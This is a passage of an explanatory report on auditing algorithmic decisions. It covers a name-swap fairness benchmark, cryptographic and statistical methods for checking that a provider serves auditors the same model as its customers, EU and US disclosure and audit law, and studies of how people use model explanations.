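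AgentFairBench applies the paired test to decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage. Starting in June 2026, Morla and colleagues recorded 7,909 decisions by four models. They wrote 48 profiles with no demographic details and gave each one six names in turn, to suggest a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman. The models decided whether to advance the candidate, approve the loan or escalate the patient, and gave a score.

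The benchmark gave each model up to five sets of instructions. Four of them told the model to decide directly, told it to reason first, told it to simulate a debate between two reviewers, or let it ask for more information. The fifth was as long as the instruction to reason but did not ask for reasoning, to check whether length alone mattered. Each decision came from a single request to the model, and the benchmark never supplied the extra information, so it tests individual decisions rather than an agent working through several steps.

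Morla and colleagues checked their software with a simulated model that took 25 points off the score of every candidate with a Black woman's name, and the software detected the disparity. Like Vohra and Ravikiran's test with planted biases, this check shows only that the method can find a large disparity. The penalty was at least nine times as large as any reliable difference the researchers later found in real models.

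One practitioner in each field reviewed the profiles, which the researchers had labeled as a clear yes, a clear no or borderline. The practitioners agreed with 92 percent of the labels in lending, 88 percent in hiring and 67 percent in triage. The labels describe how difficult each case was, so these figures don't measure the models' fairness. The triage reviewer objected that a "no" made little sense because triage sets priorities and doesn't turn patients away, so the triage results are weaker evidence.

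### Comparing six groups at once

Six random scores are normally spread wider than two. Morla and colleagues overlooked this in an early draft, where they tested six names per profile and compared the gap between the highest and lowest scores with the difference between the scores of two identical requests. The gap was about 2.4 times the difference, and they took that as evidence of substantial disparity until they realized the mistake.

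Suppose names have no effect on a model's scores, which vary randomly along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points. The average gap between the highest and lowest score is then as follows.

| Scores compared | Average gap | Relative to two scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 10.1 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 12.3 | 2.73 |

Chance alone therefore produces a ratio of 2.25 with six groups, which is nearly all of the 2.4 in the draft. The correction compares the gap among six names with the gap expected among six repeats of the same request. The typical corrected ratio was 0.88, so changing the name generally produced no more spread than repeating the request would.

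That spread could still hide a small but consistent preference. To look for one, Morla and colleagues shuffled the group labels within each profile 10,000 times and checked how often the shuffled averages differed as much as the real ones. They ran this test on 34 combinations of model, field and instructions. After they corrected for the number of tests, four combinations showed a reliable difference, all in hiring. Candidates with White men's names scored lowest in all four, trailing the highest group by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. Each group had only five names, so the cause could be something about those particular names.

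Asking for reasoning or a debate did not consistently widen the differences. A real agent might behave differently, because its early actions determine what it reads later. If a name leads it to request a reference for one candidate but not for another, the two cases then differ in more than the name. Comparing the final decisions would still measure the total effect of the name, but the tester would need a log of every step to find where the cases diverged.

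## Checking that the audited system is the one in use

The tests described so far depend on the auditor getting answers from the system that decides real cases. But a provider could give the auditor different answers from those it gives in ordinary service. Goyal, Cen and Ho found in their substituted-answer experiment that an auditor may not be able to detect this from the answers alone, so the auditor needs something to check them against.

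### Spot checks against ordinary service

The auditor can start with decisions the lender has already made. People like Ana give the auditor their applications and the lender's replies. The auditor mixes these applications into the audit and compares the new replies with the originals. If the lender uses a fixed formula, a single mismatch shows that the auditor and the customer got answers from different systems, though the lender may only have changed its threshold in between. The main difficulty is finding enough applicants.

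The auditor may need a lot of them, because a few altered answers can change the result. With 400 applications split equally between two groups, two altered answers can shift the gap in approval rates by one percentage point, as Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate. If m of n answers are altered and the auditor independently checks k of them at random, then

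P(finding at least one) = 1 − C(n − k, m) / C(n, m)

C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. With n = 400, m = 2 and k = 20, the chance is

1 − (380 × 379) / (400 × 399) ≈ 0.10

The auditor would have to check 274 answers, more than two-thirds of the total, to have a 90 percent chance of finding an altered one. Alterations are much easier to find when more answers are altered. If 20 are altered, an auditor who checks 20 answers will find at least one alteration about 65 percent of the time.

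A language model's answers vary between runs, so a mismatched answer is weak evidence that the model has changed. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a statistical test of whether a service is running the model it advertises. The auditor collects a batch of replies and calculates how unlikely each one would be if the advertised model had written it. Legitimate settings, such as a higher temperature, shift the whole batch together, so the test first removes that shift and then looks for individual replies that remain unusual. Other tests, when adjusted to tolerate the same settings, could not detect from 200 requests that a different model had written 10 percent of the replies.

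The auditor needs a way to score text with the advertised model, which is easiest if its weights are public. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) covers only models with public weights. A good match shows that the service runs the advertised model, but not that the model treats people fairly.

### Prior knowledge and several auditors

An auditor with no past decisions to compare may still know what the right answers are. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) proposes that the auditor collect cases with known outcomes, such as borrowers who repaid or defaulted, include them in the audit, and count how often the system's answers are wrong. An error rate above a set threshold suggests that the answers aren't genuine. The auditor can set the threshold using the error rate of the best available models for the task.

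The auditor has to keep the test cases private. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that if the provider knows what the auditor expects, some set of answers will always meet those expectations and also pass the fairness test. A public dataset therefore gives no protection against a provider that manipulates its answers.

Even with private data, a lender could alter some answers unnoticed. Suppose its real system would be wrong in 10 percent of 400 cases, and the auditor's threshold is 15 percent. Up to 20 altered answers could then pass, enough to shift the gap between two groups of equal size by 10 points. In experiments with census records and photographs of celebrities, the gaps that could stay hidden were often 10 to 20 points. When the audit grew from 100 to 5,000 cases, the hidden gap shrank to zero in only one of four settings, the one where the task was recognizing smiles. Models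 make few mistakes on that task, so the auditor can set a strict threshold. The guarantee also assumes that an honest lender's system always stays below the threshold, so an honest lender with a poor model could fail the audit.

Several organizations can also pool results from their private cases. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026), each auditor queries the system separately and shares only four numbers, which are the number of people tested and the number who got a positive decision in each of two groups. This protects the people in the records, but the auditors have to trust one another's figures. In one simulation, two dishonest auditors out of 22 were enough to make a model with a gap of 0.23 between the groups pass the audit.

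The proposed remedy is to have auditors report in rounds and give less weight to those whose figures are inconsistent between rounds. With this rule, no clearly unfair model passed in the experiments, even when 49 percent of the auditors were dishonest. Models close to the fairness threshold remained the hardest to judge. The method assumes, without testing, that the provider treats the auditors' queries like ordinary traffic.

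### Committing to a model before the questions are known

A commitment is a short code calculated from a file. It reveals nothing about the file, but nobody can later produce a different file that matches the code. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses one in an audit of language models. The auditor first announces what it will measure and which results count as a pass. The company then commits to the model's weights, and the auditor chooses the test questions only after that. Finally, the company runs the model on those questions and proves that the committed weights produced the result.

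Because the company commits to its model before seeing the questions, it can't adjust the model to suit them. But the commitment must cover everything that affects a decision. If Ana's lender commits only to its formula, it can lower the threshold from 70 to 50 without breaking the commitment.

The test data may need similar protection. *AudiFair* (Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) prevents either side from manipulating the test data by combining commitments with coin tossing, a procedure for producing random numbers that neither side controls. The whole audit takes place before the system goes into service and requires no customer data. For a model made of 100 small decision trees and a dataset of 10,000 cases, the proof took 42 seconds to produce and 2 seconds to check.

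### Hiding which queries belong to the audit

Godinot and colleagues use another way to hide the auditor's choice of questions from the provider. The auditor and the provider first agree on a large set of candidate cases. The provider records its answers to all of them in a table and commits to it. The auditor then picks a random subset of cases and retrieves the answers by private information retrieval, which lets the auditor look up entries without revealing which ones. The auditor sends an encrypted request, the provider's computer combines it with the entire table, and only the auditor can decrypt the result.

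Looking up an entry took about 1 millisecond in a 128-kilobyte table and 3.6 seconds in an 8-gigabyte one. The provider has more work to do, because it has to answer every candidate case. The auditor still learns only the answers it retrieves.

The provider could still alter its answers even when the queries are hidden, so the auditor also includes some cases whose answers it has obtained elsewhere. The table gives the calculated chance of detecting altered answers with 50 such cases, assuming the provider tries to hide half of an existing gap and the candidate set is twice the size of the audit.

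| Data and groups compared | Ordinary audit | Hidden queries |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card defaults, by gender | 20.2% | 36.4% |
| Criminal reoffending, by race | 67.9% | 90.0% |
| Hate speech, by language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The improvement depends on the assumption that the provider cancels exactly half of the gap in the ordinary audit but all of it in the hidden one, to be more certain of passing. If the provider canceled only half in both, the share of altered answers and the chance of detection would be about the same in the two audits, but it would fail the hidden audit about half the time. The hate speech figures are low because the gap was tiny and the smaller group made up only 8 percent of the cases, so the provider could hide the gap by altering very few answers.

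### Proving that the model produced the answer

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a calculation is correct without seeing the private numbers in it. Ana's lender could use one to prove that its committed formula and threshold produce a refusal from her inputs, without disclosing the formula or her score. The auditor needs the commitment, the answer and the proof, but not the weights.

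Producing such a proof for language models takes far longer than producing the answer. The table combines measurements by Liang and colleagues with those in *Jolt Atlas* (2026), *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026).

| Model | Part of the calculation covered | Time to produce | Time to check | Source |
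|---|---|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | All | 14 s | 0.5 s | *Jolt Atlas* |
| GPT-2 Large | All, for 16 word pieces | 526 s | Not included | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | All 47 sections | 1,256 s | 17.7 s | Lim and Yong |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | All | 388 s | 2.4 s | *Towards Verifiable AI* |
| A 13-billion-parameter model | Main operations | 131 s | Under 0.5 s | Liang and colleagues |
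| Llama 2, 70 billion | 5 of 163 sections | 1,259 s | 46.3 s | Lim and Yong |

The researchers used different computers, software and text lengths, so the table doesn't show that proofs are quicker for larger models. The 131 seconds is the sum of separate measurements of the model's operations, not the time for one complete proof. *Towards Verifiable AI* offers a faster alternative that takes 12 milliseconds to check, but it replaces the cryptographic guarantee with an assumption that different calculations leave distinguishable traces.

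Lim and Yong reduce the work by proving only a sample of the calculation. The company divides the calculation into sections and commits to the values that pass between them. The auditor then selects sections at random, and the company proves those plus the first and last sections, which connect the calculation to the question and the answer. For TinyLlama, proving seven of 47 sections took 277 seconds instead of 1,256.

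The spot-check formula applies here too. The test with the 70-billion-parameter model randomly sampled three of 161 sections. If one of the 161 was wrong, the chance of selecting it was 3/161, or 1.9 percent. With a random sample of 20 sections, it would be 12.4 percent. A valid proof of a small sample is therefore weak evidence about the unchecked sections.

The proof also applies to a converted model that uses whole-number arithmetic. The converted TinyLlama model chose the same next word piece as the original only about 85 percent of the time. If customers use the original, a proof about the converted model does not establish what they received.

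A fairness audit does not always require proofs of individual answers. *FairZK* (2025) proves a limit on a model's unfairness from its weights and summary information about the inputs. The proof took 343 seconds for a model with 47 million parameters and needed no test dataset.

### Checking decisions that customers received

*Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) applies these proofs to decisions made in everyday use. An earlier version of the paper, *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024), describes the steps and the computing resources they require. The lender first commits to its model and proves that it meets a fairness standard on a chosen dataset. The lender then signs each decision it makes, and the customer sends the auditor a commitment to the application and the decision. Later, the lender calculates the approval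 gap over all these decisions in a zero-knowledge proof. The auditor picks a random sample from each group, and the lender proves that each sampled record matches the customer's commitment and that the committed model produced the decision.

Let ε be the difference between the reported gap and the gap that an honest lender would have reported, and ν the number of decisions sampled from each group. Then

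P(detection) ≥ 1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν

A 99 percent chance of detecting a difference of two percentage points requires 459 decisions from each group, whether the lender has ten thousand customers or ten million. With 3,800 decisions from each group, the chance of missing a one-point difference is about 5 in a billion.

With OATH, each customer's exchange took about a quarter of a second. Auditing a simple statistical model on 7,600 sampled decisions took about 83 minutes on a laptop. By contrast, *FairProof* (2024), an early system that produced a proof for every answer, reportedly took nearly four minutes per query for a network with only 130 parameters. OATH depends on customers sending their commitments, and it assumes that the lender, the auditor and the customers don't collude.

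### What a valid proof leaves open

The lender can prove that its committed formula gives 50 points for the inputs in Ana's file and that a score of 50 leads to refusal under its rule. The proof is valid even if the missed payment recorded in the file is an error.

A proof about a set of test cases also doesn't show that the cases resemble the people who apply. If every test case describes someone with a steady income, the lender can prove that its formula treats two groups alike, even though their real approval rates differ because fewer people in one group have steady incomes. OATH reduces this problem by measuring the gap between groups on real applications, but those applications still don't include people whom the lender discouraged from applying.

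The lender may also replace the model after the audit. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much a one-time audit can leave open if it guarantees only that the later model gives the same answers to the audited cases. In the worst case, the approval gap can grow by at least

(N − B) / s

Suppose a lender assesses two groups of 500 people and approves half of each. There are then 500 people whose decisions could change in a way that widens the gap in approval rates. If the lender could switch to any system that agrees with the original on the audited cases, the gap could still grow by 80 percentage points after an audit of 100 cases, and by 20 after an audit of 400. In experiments with ordinary types of model, the increase was smaller, but larger audits did not eliminate it.

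### Version records and repeated audits

An auditor needs a record of every version of the model to find out whether the lender has replaced it. Each entry should contain a commitment to the formula, the threshold and the definitions of the inputs, along with the dates when that version was in use. If the lender also logs which version made each decision, the auditor can tell whether the audited system is the one that refused Ana.

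A language model needs a longer entry. Lim and Yong would include its weights and structure, how it divides text into pieces, how it chooses the next piece, and the version of the software that runs it. The entry should also include its hidden instructions. A model's commercial name is not enough, because a company can change the weights without changing the name.

The record shows which version the lender says it used, so the auditor still has to test whether customers' decisions match it. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues regard one-time audits as inherently limited and call for continuous or adaptive ones. If each independent audit has a chance p of detecting a persistent problem, the chance that at least one of r audits detects it is

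1 − (1 − p)^r

In the earlier example, checking 20 of 400 answers had a 9.8 percent chance of finding at least one of the two altered answers. If every audit contains two altered answers, the auditor needs 23 audits to have a 90 percent chance of finding one. That takes 460 checks, compared with 274 in a single audit. But spreading the checks over time gives the auditor a chance to notice a later replacement.

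This calculation holds only if each audit uses a fresh random sample. Lim and Yong can cover 12 customers' requests with one proof, which cuts the time per request from 99 seconds to about 15. But all 12 requests share the same sample of sections, so they count as one audit.

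## What the law lets people and auditors see

The law determines who can make a lender produce commitments, version records or logs. An applicant may have a right to an explanation, and a regulator may have a right to the documents behind it, but an independent researcher often has no right to either. The rules differ between Europe and the United States, and two American states will start applying new ones on January 1, 2027.

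### A refused phone contract in Vienna

When a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects someone, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets that person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The leading ruling on what this phrase means is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union.

The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, and the firm replied that further details were a trade secret. It had told CK only that it gave certain data about her equal weight, and had sent her a score that showed very good credit despite the refusal.

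An Austrian court ruled for CK in October 2019. Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided the firm had already told her enough, so she went to court again. The court appointed an expert, who said CK should get her data, the formula, the value the formula gave each item, and the ranges within which different answers were treated the same. The expert also wanted the firm to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check what it told her.

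The Court of Justice instead held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm had actually applied to her data. Giving her only a complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a system doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. The Court suggested that the Austrian judges could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result, which is what a counterfactual explanation provides. For example, Ana's lender could tell her that without the missed payment she would have scored 100 instead of 50 and received the loan.

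Ana would find that sentence easier to understand than the expert's list, but harder to check. The GDPR separately entitles her to her own data, so she can compare the missed payment with her bank statements, but she can't confirm that the formula gives 100.

The Court's ruling on trade secrets partly makes up for this. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the applicant may see. The authority or court can then check an explanation that the applicant can't, though this helps only if it has the time and expertise. The Court also held that EU law doesn't allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret.

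The right also doesn't cover decisions in which a person plays a real part. The Court of Justice had narrowed this exception in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, by treating a credit score as a decision in itself if the business that receives it relies on it heavily. Enforcement can be slow too. The Court ruled in CK's case more than five years after CK first won in Austria.

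### Reasons for refusal in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses a credit application to give the applicant the specific reasons or explain how to request them, whether a model or a loan officer made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, the lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

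The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a second notice if the lender used a credit report. The lender must name the agency that supplied the report, and the applicant can get a free copy and dispute any errors. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it. An applicant today should therefore get both the file and the reasons, while Representative Sullivan's constituents in 1975 could see only their files.

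The official commentary on Regulation B gives lenders some choice in how they identify the reasons for denying an applicant. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who scored at or slightly above the passing threshold. The factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average become the reasons.

The applicant with a steady income, a missed payment and a short residence scored 40. The table omits the 20-point bonus because it depends on two factors together.

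| Compared with | Income | Payment history | Residence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 20 points above | 15 points below | 5 points below |
| Applicants who passed with the lowest score, 90 | equal | 30 points below | equal |

Both methods make payment history the top reason, but only the first comparison would let the lender list residence as a second. The commentary forbids leaving out a principal reason, so the lender couldn't cite only her short residence, even though it had lowered her score.

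The commentary also says that a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone. The lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. An American notice can therefore name the right input without telling Ana what would have got her the loan. The European explanation can be more useful on that point, but she has to request it, and most people who never suspect an error probably won't.

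### What EU law gives deployers, regulators and researchers

The EU's AI Act also requires disclosure to regulators and to businesses that use "high-risk" systems, a category that includes most software for judging creditworthiness or choosing job candidates. The developer must write technical documentation that covers the system's general logic, its training data and what it is designed to optimize. Such a document for the American hospital algorithm would have shown a regulator that its target was cost. The system must also keep automatic logs, and the developer must give the business that uses it, which the Act calls the deployer, instructions describing its purpose, accuracy and limitations.

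These duties were due to start in August 2026, but earlier that year the EU postponed them through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October, the rules for systems such as credit scoring and hiring now apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2, 2028.

| Who receives it | What they receive | Status in December 2026 |
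|---|---|---|
| Businesses using a high-risk system | Instructions on its purpose, accuracy, limits and inputs | Postponed to December 2027 |
| People affected by its decisions | Notice of its use; on request, its role and the main elements of the decision | No practical effect expected before December 2027 |
| Regulators | Documentation, logs and datasets; source code as a last resort | For high-risk systems, depends on the postponed duties |
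| Companies building on a general-purpose model | Documentation of its abilities and limits | In force since August 2025 |
| The public | A summary of a general-purpose model's training content | In force since August 2025, with time until August 2027 for older models |
| Approved researchers | Nonpublic data from very large online platforms | In force since October 2025 |

The Act's right to an explanation would help people whom the GDPR leaves out, because it also covers decisions that a person makes with a system's help. Its start date is less clear than the others. The part of the Act that contains it generally took effect in August 2026, but the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for those are not yet in force. An applicant who relied on the right today would probably fail.

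The EU delayed the rules because the official technical standards were not ready. Companies that follow these standards are presumed to comply with the Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still writing the rest. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the EU merely bought time and left the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. The delay leaves applicants without the documentation and notices for another 16 months. Some may wait longer, since the Act largely exempts private companies' systems that are already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly.

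Regulators will have the widest access. They can demand the training and test data, but they can see source code only if they show that they need it and that testing and documents were not enough. This is close to the position Google took while lawmakers were drafting the Act, except that regulators can still get the code if the other methods fail. Companies may not keep the required logs long enough to help someone like CK, because the Act's minimum is six months, although other laws can require them to keep logs longer.

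The AI Act gives independent researchers no comparable right. The Digital Services Act does, but only for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so researchers can't use it to examine a bank's credit model or an employer's screening software. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks their independence, their data security and whether the project concerns a systemic risk to the EU, such as the spread of illegal content. The platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets. A separate provision covers data that anyone can see on the platform. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for violations that included obstructing researchers' access to this public data.

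### New York City's audit law

New York City requires audits of hiring software and makes employers publish the results. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has checked it within the past year. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains the calculation. The auditor finds the share of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two that the tool selects. The impact ratio is then

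Impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 60 percent of men and 45 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. The employer publishes the ratios, the selection rates, the number of applicants in each category, the number whose category is unknown, and the source of the data. The auditor may leave out a category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. Estimating people's race from their names is not allowed, so an employer that gets too few answers from applicants must use other employers' data or test data.

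For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this measure can't reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose half of group A scores 95 and half 45, while half of group B scores 65 and half 35. If the groups are the same size, the median is 55, half of each group is above it, and the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But an employer that interviews only people who score above 80 will interview nobody from group B.

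Pooling employers' data can also hide a gap. Suppose a tool selects 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B at one employer, and the reverse at another. If both groups have the same number of applicants at both employers, the pooled ratio is 1.0, although each employer's ratio is 0.67.

A published ratio doesn't show which inputs caused a gap or whether the candidates were equally qualified. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave many decisions to the auditor, including how to access the system, what further evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The law doesn't set a ratio that a tool must meet, so an employer can publish one that shows a large gap and keep using the tool, unless another law forbids the discrimination.

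Few employers have published audit reports or candidate notices. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of only 19 audits in the law's first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers' websites. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and the required candidate notices from 13.

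These figures don't mean that the other employers broke the law. The law applies only if the tool's output is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules a human conclusion. Employers judge for themselves whether their use meets one of these conditions, and they don't have to publish their reasoning. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is violating the law, using the software in a way the law doesn't cover, or not using it at all.

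The state comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same set.

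The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. It can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, has made enforcement more aggressive in general. That may improve compliance with the audit law, but full compliance would still produce only the ratios.

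### New rules in Colorado and California

Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required companies to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, but a federal court blocked it in April 2026, two months before it was due to take effect (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). In May the state replaced it with a less demanding law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which concentrates on notices, correction and human review. The new law applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. California's new privacy regulations on automated decisions take effect the same day, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's law.

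| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Those whose output materially influences a decision, even if a person makes it | Those that replace human decisions, with no meaningful human involvement |
| Organizations covered | Businesses of any size, and nonprofits | Businesses above a revenue threshold, or that handle or sell a lot of personal data |
| Before the decision | Notice that the organization uses such a system | Notice that also describes the types of personal information that affect the output |
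| After the decision | If the result is unfavorable, an account of the system's role within 30 days | On request, how the system processed the person's information and how the business used the output |
| Ways to object | Correction of false data; human review where commercially reasonable | An opt-out or an appeal to a person, with exceptions |

An employer whose recruiter properly reviews each score and has the power to overrule it would fall outside California's rules, but Colorado's could still apply. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

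Rejected applicants in Colorado can also request the system's name, version number and developer, and the types and sources of data it used. Companies must keep compliance records for three years, and these can include the version identifiers and change logs that an auditor would need.

But the act doesn't expressly entitle applicants to the reasons for a decision. The person who reviews a contested decision must have access to the principal factors behind the output, while the applicant gets only a description of the decision and the system's role in it. Refused borrowers will still get reasons under federal law, but rejected job candidates may not.

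Colorado also treats trade secrets differently from the EU. A company may decide for itself to withhold them and doesn't need a court or authority to review them first, as long as it tells the applicant. Applicants can't sue under the act, so they depend on the attorney general, who must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before going to court. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for this work in the first year, enough for 0.4 of a full-time post.

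The attorney general's rules could fill some of these gaps, but the October version was still a draft. Its cover letter said that enforcement would at first focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise isn't binding, and asked that companies get at least 12 months to comply once the rules are final. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules.

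### What a lawsuit can uncover

People who can't get information through a notice can sometimes get it by suing. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says that companies using Workday's hiring software rejected him for more than 100 positions, often within minutes. He sued Workday in 2023 and wants to represent other applicants too.

Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that on June 22, 2026, Judge Rita Lin allowed most of the disputed claims to continue. Workday had argued that California's discrimination laws don't protect applicants who live in other states and apply for jobs outside California. Lin held that the laws may protect these applicants, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday directed the conduct from its California headquarters. She also kept a claim that the software violates federal law by using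 signs of disability, such as gaps in work history. A claim about Asian American applicants failed on procedural grounds. Claims on behalf of Black applicants, women and people over 40 remain.

Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology uses only qualifications, not protected traits. Even if true, that wouldn't settle the disability claim, because a gap in employment can be a proxy for an illness that isn't among the software's inputs. The ruling doesn't settle the claim either, because at this stage a judge decides only whether the allegations would break the law if they were true.

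Claims that survive the ruling can proceed to discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. The plaintiffs can seek test results, design documents and records of decisions, and the court can limit who sees any trade secrets. According to court filings, Workday's software rejected about 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue. Few outside auditors could expect to get data on that scale, but the public may never see it if the parties settle.

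### Testing without permission

A residents' group that sends a lender fictitious applications could be prosecuted. In the United States, knowingly making a false statement to influence a federally insured bank's loan decision is a federal crime, and the statute has no general exception for research. The group would do better to recruit real applicants, or to ask the lender or a regulator to run the test.

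The Fair Housing Act gives testers a clearer right to sue than most other laws do. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a Black tester could sue over false information that no apartments were available, even though she had never intended to rent one. She could sue because the Act gives everyone a right to truthful information about available housing.

People who test websites have also worried that breaking a site's terms of service, for example by creating a fake profile, might be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids access to a computer without authorization. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court held that researchers who planned to test job sites for discrimination would not violate the act by breaking the sites' terms. The Supreme Court read the act narrowly the next year, in *Van Buren v. United States*. But a company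 can still sue for breach of contract or close the tester's account. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its site.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue people who do research in good faith and report flaws responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts. To stop companies from favoring friendly researchers, an independent body such as a university could help decide who qualifies, and people who lost their accounts could appeal.

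Conditions on reporting and behavior partly guard against criminals who claim to be doing research while trying to extract dangerous instructions from a chatbot, since a company could still act against anyone who broke the conditions or caused harm. A harder problem is that a company's promise binds only that company. Only legislation can stop a prosecutor, or a person whose data the researcher collected, from taking action. A US Senate proposal, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, included such protection for research and journalism on large social media platforms, but it would not have helped anyone testing a lender.

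Testers with a safe harbor would still have only black-box access. The company wouldn't have to show them its documents or training data.

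## What openness changes in practice

Laws that require explanations, documents and published audits are based on the assumption that openness improves decisions. For that to happen, people have to understand what they see, use it to decide better, and get the organization to correct any fault they find. Researchers have tested the first two steps in controlled experiments, but the evidence on the third comes mostly from individual cases.

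### Apartments with too many bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum, much like the lender's formula without the bonus. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predictions. The model used two inputs for some participants and eight for others, and about half of each group could also see the weights.

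The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model. The others guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the apartment's price. People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it better. But they followed its predictions no more closely than other participants followed those of the eight-input model, which they saw only as a black box. Following the model more closely would have helped on ordinary apartments, where its average error was smaller than theirs.

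The last two apartments were unusual. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Participants who were shown the weights had the information that explained the error, yet they corrected it less than participants who weren't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, had the same result.

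In the third experiment, participants gave an estimate before they saw the model and another one afterward. The researchers could then measure how far the model had moved them:

Weight of advice = |second estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $600,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and moves to $900,000 gives the prediction a weight of 0.75. People gave about the same weight to the predictions of the visible two-input model and the eight-input black box. Those who saw the model's own weights were better at correcting its mistakes in this experiment than in the first two.

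Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself, and that making an estimate first had led them to look at it properly. In the fourth experiment, they gave some participants a note pointing out which apartments were unusual. With the note, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. A lender that wants its loan officers to catch errors might therefore do better to flag unusual applicants than to show them its formula, although the participants were members of the public, not professionals.

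### More confidence without more accuracy

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 case reviews. Most of the research team came from the fraud-detection company Feedzai. Participants saw either no explanation or a bar chart of Shapley values with a short list of reasons. The researchers calculated the values in eight ways, which differed in how they filled in missing inputs.

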